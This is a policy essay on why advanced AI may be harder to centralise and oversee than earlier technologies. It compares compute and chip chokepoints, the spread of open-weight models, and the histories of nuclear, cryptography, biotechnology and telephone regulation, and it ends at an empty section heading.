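# Why advanced AI may be harder to centralise and oversee than earlier technologies

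## What does it mean to centralise or oversee a technology?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the engineering of computer systems that do things people usually think require intelligence, such as writing, programming or recognising a face. Modern systems learn these abilities from examples rather than from rules that someone has written out. Current policy debates centre on general-purpose systems, where a single system can draft a contract, debug software and answer a question about chemistry. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months.

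Two worries about frontier models seem to contradict each other but are mostly compatible. A handful of companies build the models, and critics fear the power this gives those companies. Other developers match the models within months, and some let anyone download the result, so critics (often the same people) also fear that no authority could stop AI. The worries are compatible because of what a model physically is, which parts of making one cost money, and which parts anyone can copy.

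### Making and running a frontier model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI, with skilled people needed to combine them. The data is mostly text and images, much of it from the internet. The algorithms are the procedures by which the model learns. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, and can be counted in arithmetic operations or in chips.

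The model begins as a network of simple processing units with a very large number of connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and at the start the weights are useless. In pre-training, the long first stage, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples. A language model is typically trained to predict the next word of a text. Whenever the prediction is off, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

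In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward it for outputs that people prefer or that a computer can verify as correct, as in mathematics. This stage takes less compute than pre-training but a lot of human labour. Developers then build a product around the model, with a chat window, access to the web, and filters that block harmful requests. The filters are separate from the weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters.

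At the end of training, the company owns a file containing the model's weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* describes the weights of an early version of Claude, the model of the American company Anthropic, as filling about a terabyte. In October 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French company Mistral had put a model with a trillion weights on a public download site. At one byte per weight, this much newer model would also fill about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Mistral Large 4 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download, run and modify its weights.

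To run a model, an operator loads a copy of the weights onto chips, sends in a request and gets back an output. This is called inference. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a single copy might need only a few dozen chips, a tiny fraction of what training takes. But the copies that serve millions of people fill whole data centres, and most AI compute is used for inference, even though one training run uses vastly more than one answer. Recent models also write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they reply, which makes each reply more expensive.

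Developers spend most of their research money on finding out what works. The resources needed to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of the models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments, computer-generated training data and models that were never released. The share spent on final runs was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies.

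A follower who learns from the leader which ideas work could in principle skip much of that exploration. It is hard to tell from three companies whether followers save that much. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea but Z.ai's share does not, and the error bars are wide.

Copying a trained AI model's weights costs almost nothing. A chip is like any other machine in that only one person can use all of it at a time, and its owner can switch it off. But weights are a file, so copying them leaves the original in place, and a developer cannot recall them once they are published.

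### Centralisation, oversight and power

Centralising a technology means bringing its production or use under the control of one or a few authorities. The easiest way to do this is to hold a chokepoint, a scarce input or facility that everyone who wants the technology needs. A chokepoint lets its owner restrict access, but the owner may well prefer to sell to anyone, in which case the technology spreads anyway.

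Oversight is the ability of an outside body to see what a developer or user does and to correct it. Sastry and colleagues treat visibility and enforcement as separate capacities that a government has to build. They note that until late 2023, the US government had little visibility and typically learned of a new frontier model only after its developer had announced it publicly.

Concentration of power is the accumulation of economic, political or military power among a few actors, whether or not anyone planned it. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist, a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber.

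Centralisation, oversight and power do not always go together. A town's water company is a monopoly, but it has little power over anyone because an inspector tests the water and a regulator caps the bill. Millions of households own wood-burning stoves, which no central body runs, and hardly anyone checks what comes out of the chimneys. Anyone with a laptop can write a smartphone app, but Apple and Google still have power over app makers because they decide which apps reach most phones.

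AI allows the same combinations. In one of Stead and Hobbs's routes to extreme concentration of power, a developer makes its systems widely available but still captures almost all of the economic benefit. Conversely, a government laboratory working in secret could centralise AI completely and escape all outside oversight.

The literature uses "centralisation" in more than one sense. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists "power centralization" among the dangers of AI, meaning the concentration of power and resources among those who own or can use powerful AI. Other writers recommend centralising AI as a safety measure. They may not disagree with the survey, since it concerns who ends up with power and they are describing who is allowed to build the technology.

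Concentration also has degrees. Stead and Hobbs call it "extreme" only when AI lets a small group severely disempower the majority and entrench itself so firmly that nobody can contest or reverse the result. An ordinary monopoly falls far short of this. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that such an extreme position is likely to last because the people in it would probably use their advantage in AI to secure it.

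Spreading advanced AI more widely is the obvious remedy for concentration, but it makes oversight harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits open-weight models with decentralising power and helping safety research. It also warns that users can easily disable external safeguards on these models and tamper with the models as they like. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor diffuse access is automatically safe, and that much depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions. That seems right, but it leaves open how a government would hold five million users to account, which is a different task from the more familiar one of holding five companies to account.

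### Why AI looks both concentrated and uncontrollable

AI can be divided into three layers: the inputs (chips and money), the newest models, and the abilities that last year's models had. People who call AI too concentrated and people who call it impossible to contain are mostly talking about different layers.

Very few actors control the inputs to advanced AI. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* calls specialised chips the most important physical input to training and running AI, and reports that a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them. Chip manufacturing is therefore a true chokepoint. Money is a weaker barrier, but it is rising, with Anthropic's spending on compute growing fourfold a year according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

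The newest models are nearly as concentrated. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The leading developers also tend not to release their models' weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces a ranking from 1 September 2026 in which the top four models were closed, meaning that outsiders could use them but not download them, and the next four were open. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it has no motive to exaggerate the lead of closed models.

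Last year's abilities are harder to centralise, because followers may already have matched them. The capability lag is the time between a leading model reaching a level of ability and a follower matching it. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For cyber abilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October.

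The need for hardware does not delay wider access to advanced AI for long either. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from six to twelve months earlier. The lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

So both worries are accurate, but they apply to different parts of the subject. A company or government that controls the chips and the newest models has a head start of some months over everyone else, and it has to keep spending more to maintain it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds a similar split in the market. Competition among models has been lively over the past three years, but structural risks persist elsewhere in the chain that supplies and uses them.

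An open-weight model that trails the best closed models by several months can still be dangerous, because the harm someone can do with it depends on its own abilities, whether or not a better model exists. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, matches the level the best closed models had reached on Epoch AI's cyber index six to seven months earlier. Epoch's researchers used it to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, and each attack cost roughly $1,000. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users.

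The spread of weights also does not give everyone the same ability to use them. Someone who downloads a large model still needs chips to run it. A few dozen chips will run one copy or a small number of copies, while a large company runs enough to serve whole countries. If AI takes over a growing share of ordinary work, the number of copies an organisation can run may matter more than how good each copy is. Power could then stay concentrated among those who own the most chips, even if every model were open-weight.

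### Three claims, and a doubt about the premise

People who find this combination alarming usually make three claims, often in one breath:

1. AI is harder to centralise than earlier technologies were.
2. AI is harder to oversee than earlier technologies were.
3. This is a break from the past and not a stronger dose of something familiar.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. The claim about centralisation depends heavily on which technology AI is compared with. AI will look hard to centralise compared with a technology that needs a rare ore, but quite ordinary compared with one that can be fully described in a published paper. The claim also depends on which layer of AI is meant, since chips pass through a supply chokepoint and the abilities AI systems already had last year do not.

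The claim about oversight covers two separate gaps in what outsiders can see. Companies disclose little about how they build and test their most advanced models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models used only inside a company are especially hard for outsiders to study. Open-weight models run on private machines, where nobody monitors their use. A law could in principle require companies to disclose more, but it is much less clear what law would reveal how people use a model they have downloaded.

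The most ambitious claim is that AI marks a break from earlier technologies. Its best-known advocate is Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, who has argued that technologies of this kind are hard to contain. Evidence that AI is hard to control isn't enough to support the claim, because many earlier technologies were too. For the claim to hold, AI must either be much harder to control than they were or have some property they lacked.

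Some people doubt that AI is capable enough for its control to matter much, because the systems still invent facts, often do worse at real work than on tests, and may be near the limit of current methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly agrees. It calls capabilities "jagged", with failures at simple tasks alongside success at hard ones, and it considers a slowdown or plateau before 2030 plausible, along with continued progress and dramatic acceleration. If the doubters are right, control of a frontier model matters about as much as control of a good spreadsheet program. The Firefox attacks make that view hard to defend, at least for computer security.

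## Which earlier technologies were kept under central control, and what made that possible?

The earlier technologies people compare AI to have been controlled to very different degrees. Eighty years after the first nuclear test, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Strong cryptography, which the United States also once classed as a weapon, is now in every smartphone. A treaty bans biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Telephone and electricity networks became monopolies in most places, and governments found them fairly easy to regulate.

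Governments also sought different kinds of control in each case. They tried to keep nuclear weapons and cryptography away from other people. They tried to stop one use of biology while encouraging the rest. They wanted only to regulate the phone company's prices and conduct, and were happy for everyone to have a phone.

### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, so a plant has to concentrate that isotope. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and another plant has to separate it chemically from the spent fuel. Both routes require industrial facilities, and each additional bomb needs more fissile material.

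In 1945 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and some of its officials were willing to give up the monopoly. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal Plan in March 1946. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they wanted a United Nations authority to own and run all uranium mining, refining and production of fissile material. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no single country would end up with all of them if the scheme collapsed.

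President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American proposal to the UN that June. Baruch kept the authority but returned mining and refining to private industry. He also wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters and to threaten violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. The Soviet Union would have to submit to a survey of its resources at the start, before the Americans had given up much. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, compared this to making the Soviets show their only two cards and then deciding whether to go on with the game.

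The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order a few days later. Countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would stay. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely seen as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to spying, and perhaps to a preventive strike on whatever the inspectors found. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb. Many American officials did not want to give up their own bombs because they expected to stay ahead for years, but the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949.

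The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for about four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The bomb spread even though making it required a scarce material and some of the largest factories in the world.

By then most experts expected the spread to continue. Arguing for a nuclear test ban in March 1963, John F. Kennedy said he feared that the four nuclear powers might become ten by 1970, and that a president in the 1970s might face "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with the bomb (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states, far fewer than Kennedy feared.

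Carl Robichaud, in the magazine *Asterisk*, credits several mutually reinforcing measures with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without the bomb promised not to acquire it and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their civilian programmes stayed civilian. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the countries that exported nuclear equipment drew up a list of items they would sell only under IAEA inspection. These controls worked because a bomb requires fissile material, and a country that could not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel could not make any, even if it had many physicists.

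Inspection mattered because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a warhead. A satellite can find the plant, but inspectors have to go inside to learn what it is for. Governments tolerated inspections partly because nuclear plants are separate from other military and industrial sites, so an inspector who has seen all of a country's reactors still knows very little about its tanks or its car industry.

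The inspections had large gaps. Under the basic agreement, each country declares which sites the IAEA may visit, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme that became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then wrote stricter rules, which about 140 states have accepted voluntarily.

Security guarantees gave countries less reason to build their own nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that went without the bomb, and the Soviet Union restrained its own allies' nuclear ambitions. Sanctions also deterred countries from building weapons, as did military force, such as Israel's bombing of reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

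These controls limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons much better than the number of weapons. By Robichaud's count, the two superpowers together still had about 57,000 when the Cold War ended. The controls are also under strain. SIPRI reports that the treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, and that several countries without the bomb are showing more interest in nuclear protection.

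### Strong cryptography

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the twentieth century, almost only governments had the strongest methods, because these required special equipment and training that agencies guarded closely. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a paper on public-key cryptography, in which each user has two linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it, so two strangers can communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a secret.

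The idea quickly turned into products, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015), a history by the Washington think tank New America. Three mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a working system by 1977. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let anyone with a personal computer encrypt email and files.

The American government responded with two policies, the older of which restricted exports. *It Came From Planet Clipper* explains that Americans could make and use any encryption at home but could not sell strong encryption to foreigners. The paper suggests that the rule probably slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States too. This is plausible, because few software companies want to maintain a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else.

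The other policy was the Clipper Chip, which the White House announced in April 1993. The chip would give telephones strong encryption, but a copy of every chip's key would be split between two federal agencies, which would combine the halves for police with legal authority. The government received 320 public comments on the proposal, and New America reports that two were favourable. Senator Patrick Leahy asked whether the chip would be effective when criminals could use PGP instead.

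The export rules also failed. Companies could generally export only products with short keys, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one of those keys in about a week using idle workstations. The rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper, shipped the books to Europe and scanned the pages back into working software. In January 2000 the Clinton administration let companies export most mass-market encryption after a single government review. According to *Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, it had also given up on controlling encryption within the United States.

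*A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the deciding factor in the end of the key-holding policy was the industry's warning that the policy would hold back American technology firms abroad. I think the difficulty of containing mathematics also contributed.

Foreign customers could reject American products with a built-in back door only because published methods let programmers in other countries write good encryption themselves.

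### Biotechnology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried about what they might create, such as a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause the riskiest experiments, and they largely did. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the experiments.

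They agreed that riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

People often cite the Asilomar conference as an example of scientists governing themselves, but it had some unusual advantages. The field was small enough for its leading figures to fit in one room, and the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. Most American researchers in the field also depended on the NIH for money, so a laboratory that ignored the guidelines could lose its funding. This gave the NIH some control, although it had no legal authority over private companies, which followed the guidelines voluntarily.

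The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but has no inspection agency. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, argues that this is because some powerful countries placed little value on the weapons. They had others they considered more effective, so monitoring one another seemed less essential. The later treaty on chemical weapons does include monitoring, because armies thought chemical weapons were more useful in battle.

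The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, saying it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

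That objection was partly self-serving, but the difficulty is real. The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and the tanks fit in an ordinary building. Biotechnology is also used throughout medicine and farming, so inspectors would see much that has nothing to do with weapons.

Trager still thinks the convention did some good. Hardly any government now admits to having biological weapons, and a scientist who worked on them could not say so openly, which probably makes recruitment harder. But the convention did not stop a superpower from cheating.

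### Telephones and electricity

The telephone monopoly was unstable at first. After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of rival companies formed in the United States, and by 1907 they had about half of the country's telephones. Many towns had two networks that did not connect, so some businesses paid for two phones. The Bell company, by then called AT&T, bought many of its rivals. In 1913, under threat of an antitrust case, it promised to limit these purchases and to connect the remaining independents to its long-distance lines.

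Governments gradually settled on regulated monopoly, in which one company gets a territory to itself and in return has to serve everyone there at prices a public commission approves. Electricity came under the same system. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main power company, called for state regulation as early as 1898, partly because he preferred a commission to competitors and city politicians. Wisconsin and New York set up strong commissions in 1907, and most states followed. For telephones, Congress created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1934.

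This oversight was easier because telephone service was concentrated in one company, so a commission had only one set of accounts to read and one management to summon. The company could not threaten to leave, since it had invested its money in poles and wires that it could not move. Nobody could run a secret telephone network either, because the lines would be visible from the street.

Regulating a single telephone company had drawbacks. AT&T banned customers from attaching other firms' equipment to its phones, and the FCC backed the ban even for the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece for privacy. A court overruled the commission in 1956. A regulator that deals with one company for decades may come to see things the company's way. The arrangement lasted until 1984, when AT&T gave up its local networks after the Justice Department sued.

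A single supplier is easy to oversee only if the regulator's authority covers all of the supplier's business. In the 1920s, electricity holding companies bought utilities across many states, and a state commission could not properly examine a parent company based in another state. Samuel Insull's group collapsed in 1932, wiping out many small investors, and Congress restricted such companies in 1935.

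### The conditions that favoured control

Five features seem to have made some technologies easier to control centrally. The first two are a scarce physical input, which someone can withhold, and large facilities, which outsiders can find. The third is having few legitimate uses, so that a restriction annoys few people. The fourth is slow change, which gives institutions time to catch up. The fifth is that a copy costs about as much as the original, so preventing a second bomb or telephone line is much like preventing the first.

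| Technology | Scarce physical input | Large, visible facilities | Few legitimate uses | Slow change | Copies cost as much as the original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes: fissile material | Mostly | Yes for bombs, less so for reactors | Yes | Nearly | Few owners, many weapons |
| Strong cryptography | No | No | No | No | No | Export controls collapsed |
| Biotechnology | Rarely | No | No | No | No: organisms reproduce | Safety rules in funded laboratories; a weapons ban without inspection |
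| Telephones and electricity | Yes: wires and rights of way | Yes | No | Yes | Nearly | Regulated monopoly for decades |
| AI | Yes for training: advanced chips | Yes for training, no for running one copy | No | No | No: weights are a file | Undecided |

AI meets only some of the conditions for central control. Training a frontier model takes scarce chips in large data centres, but the model's weights are as easy to copy as any other file. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) warns that smaller, open and decentralised models may weaken even the conditions that AI now meets.

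Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, because four of the five conditions line up almost perfectly with the results, and the cases where control lasted have nearly all of them. The exception is the condition that a technology has few legitimate uses. Telephones had many and were still easy to regulate, presumably because nobody was trying to keep them from the public. Having few legitimate uses matters for banning a technology, but much less for supervising its supplier.

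AI is hard to predict from history because it separates conditions that used to come together. It takes a huge, visible plant to make but almost no effort to copy, and none of these four earlier technologies had that combination.

The conditions that make central control possible can also change. Cryptography was fairly easy to control while it needed special machines, but nearly impossible once it was software for home computers. Kembery cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. If that continues, a chokepoint that limits who can train this year's best models will not limit who can train equally capable models a few years later.

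### Is nuclear arms control a model for AI?

Several prominent people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and UN secretary-general António Guterres, have proposed an international agency for AI like the IAEA. The idea is appealing because the IAEA lets countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes while outsiders check that they are not building weapons, and advanced chips seem like a natural counterpart to fissile material.

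McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, suggests that governments could track the chips used in training much as they track plutonium, and that a treaty might attach a stigma to the most dangerous uses of AI. But he expects copying to put any such stigma under serious pressure, and notes that the nuclear treaty took about 25 years to negotiate and bring into force.

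Critics think comparing AI to nuclear technology is misleading. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes three objections. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear technology has few. Second, a cartel of suppliers could not deny everyone else the inputs for AI, since smugglers already move advanced chips and rival manufacturers will eventually catch up. Third, AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves, whereas even a crude, old nuclear bomb transforms how other countries treat its owner.

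The objection about inputs is ultimately right, but it makes nuclear materials sound easier to control than they were. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrongly believed the Soviet Union lacked enough good uranium ore to build a bomb soon. The lasting obstacle was processing the ore, and advanced chips are also scarce because they are hard to make. The more important difference is that every bomb must contain fissile material, while a model can be copied without the chips that trained it. Withholding uranium therefore prevents any further bombs, but once a model is finished, withholding chips can't stop people from copying it, only from running it on a large scale.

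The strength of the objection about gradual value depends on the danger in question. In a contest between great powers, last year's model may be worth little against this year's. But a criminal breaking into a hospital's computers only needs a model that is good enough, so AI also has thresholds for that kind of danger, even if they are less obvious than a nuclear test. AI Frontiers also acknowledges that a breakthrough to superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons.

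Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, put more weight on who builds the technology. They count 51 notable machine-learning models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. The early nuclear programmes belonged to states, so a treaty between states covered nearly everyone who mattered. They also argue that nuclear technology has a firm line between peaceful and military use, while the same AI system could help a chemist find a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent. The nuclear line is less firm than they suggest, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, and Robichaud points out that a patient government can come close to building a bomb without breaking the rules. Still, nuclear inspectors know which materials to look for, whereas there is no agreed list of dangerous AI activities.

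Another obstacle to inspecting AI, which critics mention less often, is how much an inspector might learn. Nuclear inspections reveal little beyond the nuclear programme, but an inspector with real access to a company's or an army's AI systems might learn about products, intelligence work and weapons. The Soviet Union refused to be that transparent in 1946, when only atomic energy was at issue.

Both groups of critics prefer other models. AI Frontiers prefers bodies that set standards for things everybody uses, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero favour agreements about behaviour, such as the American-Soviet deal on incidents at sea, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres but not the ships themselves. Such rules are much easier to agree on, but violations usually become visible only after the harm is done. That is acceptable for a near-collision at sea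 and much less so for an engineered epidemic.

Robichaud questions an assumption that both sides tend to share, that nuclear weapons stayed rare because of physics. Knowledge of how to build them spread early, and countries of modest means, such as Pakistan and North Korea, succeeded once they were determined enough. From the 1950s, about a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons, including Sweden, Canada and Australia. About two dozen countries still keep part of the necessary capability in reserve. On this account, there are nine nuclear states mainly because most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of nuclear weapons and decided against them.

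I find this largely convincing as history, though physics made the politics manageable.

Building a nuclear bomb takes an industrial plant, so only states could do it, and only a few dozen governments had to choose restraint. Emilio Segrè, a physicist on the wartime project, remarked that all the planning would have come to nothing if a few nuclear measurements had differed by a factor of two. If they had differed in the other direction and made bombs cheap, treaties and guarantees could not have covered everyone able to build one.

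The political explanation is encouraging for AI in one respect, because it suggests that controls on a key input could still work even if some of it gets past them. Nuclear controls were also imperfect, but they gave governments time to change one another's incentives. Early rules can also be weak and improve later, as the IAEA's did after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

Countries have weaker incentives to forgo advanced AI than they had to forgo nuclear weapons. An American promise of protection could replace most of what a bomb would have done for West Germany or Japan, but it is hard to think of a promise that would replace a technology useful in every office and laboratory. Zaidi and Dafoe note that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate, while AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful. The revulsion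 against nuclear weapons also came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. And once a model's weights are public, everyone who has downloaded them would have to show restraint too.

Trager observes that arms control generally doesn't happen when it limits the power of the powerful. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, and most others accepted this because they had decided they could do without them. An AI treaty on the same pattern would preserve the lead of the countries and companies now ahead, but few governments have decided they can do without advanced AI.

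## How concentrated is advanced AI now, and what concentrates it?

A government that wants advanced AI usually has to get it from one of a few companies, which depend on even fewer suppliers. One company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, five companies own most of the world's AI chips, and about eight developers have a model that is the best available at its price.

### From chip designs to finished models

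The American company Nvidia dominates AI chip design. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Google came second with its TPU, which it mainly uses in its own data centres. China's Huawei accounted for about 6% of chips in 2025. Nvidia's share could well fall, because Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

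Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all of these AI chips except Huawei's, and it also leads the wider contract chipmaking market. It had 72.5% of that market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC had 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures cover all contract chips, including those in phones and cars, so they understate TSMC's share of AI chips.

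TSMC also depends on a small number of suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of both this memory and the capacity for packaging it with processors. A newcomer with a better chip design would still have to outbid them for memory and packaging.

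Most finished chips end up with five American companies, called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

All of them except Meta rent computing to other companies over the internet, a business known as the cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 67% of spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*). In the year to the third quarter, Google's share rose by three percentage points and Amazon's fell by three (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, entered the top ten for the first time.

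Few other companies could afford to build on this scale. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* estimates that the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and forecasts $660 billion for 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) projected over $1 trillion for the hyperscalers in 2027. These companies can spend so much because their older businesses, such as advertising and office software, make a lot of money. However, AI now uses up most of their operating profits.

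By one OECD measure, the number of leading AI developers rose from two to eight in three years. The measure counts developers on what the OECD calls the AI economic frontier, which offer the best performance available at a given price. The eight include specialised newcomers from the United States and China as well as technology giants. Behind them, the number of language model developers grew from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The OECD still describes the market as "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few sellers dominate it, because entering it costs so much.

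A developer can reach the OECD's frontier with a cheap model of middling ability, so probably fewer than eight companies build the most capable models. Ranking models by training compute gives a shorter list of companies. Our World in Data, a research site, reported in December 2026 that the seven models with the highest estimated training compute all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. But this list leaves out some leaders, because about half of the notable models have no estimate and many of those are among the newest.

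### How much of the world's compute the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% between them. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what appears in an Instagram feed.

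Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative. In September it published more detailed ones in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. The ranges around these estimates are wide, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

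Those middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The world total is also uncertain, because nobody knows exactly how long chips take to start running in a data centre after they are sold. If it takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the developers used just over half. So "under half" is a reasonable guess, but not certain.

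The share of the top two could grow quickly. Epoch AI offers a simple illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple what they use every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, so after *t* years it is

20% × (4/3)^*t*

This gives 27% after one year and 36% after two. It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five.

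The growth in this illustration can't continue much longer than that, because nobody can use more than all of the world's compute. As the top developers approached that limit, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry made and installed chips. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require the whole industry's capital spending to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

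More recent figures are broadly consistent with the assumptions. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that spending on compute was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Spending is only a rough guide to compute, since prices change, but the leaders' compute does seem to be growing faster than the industry's.

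### Why large developers have an advantage

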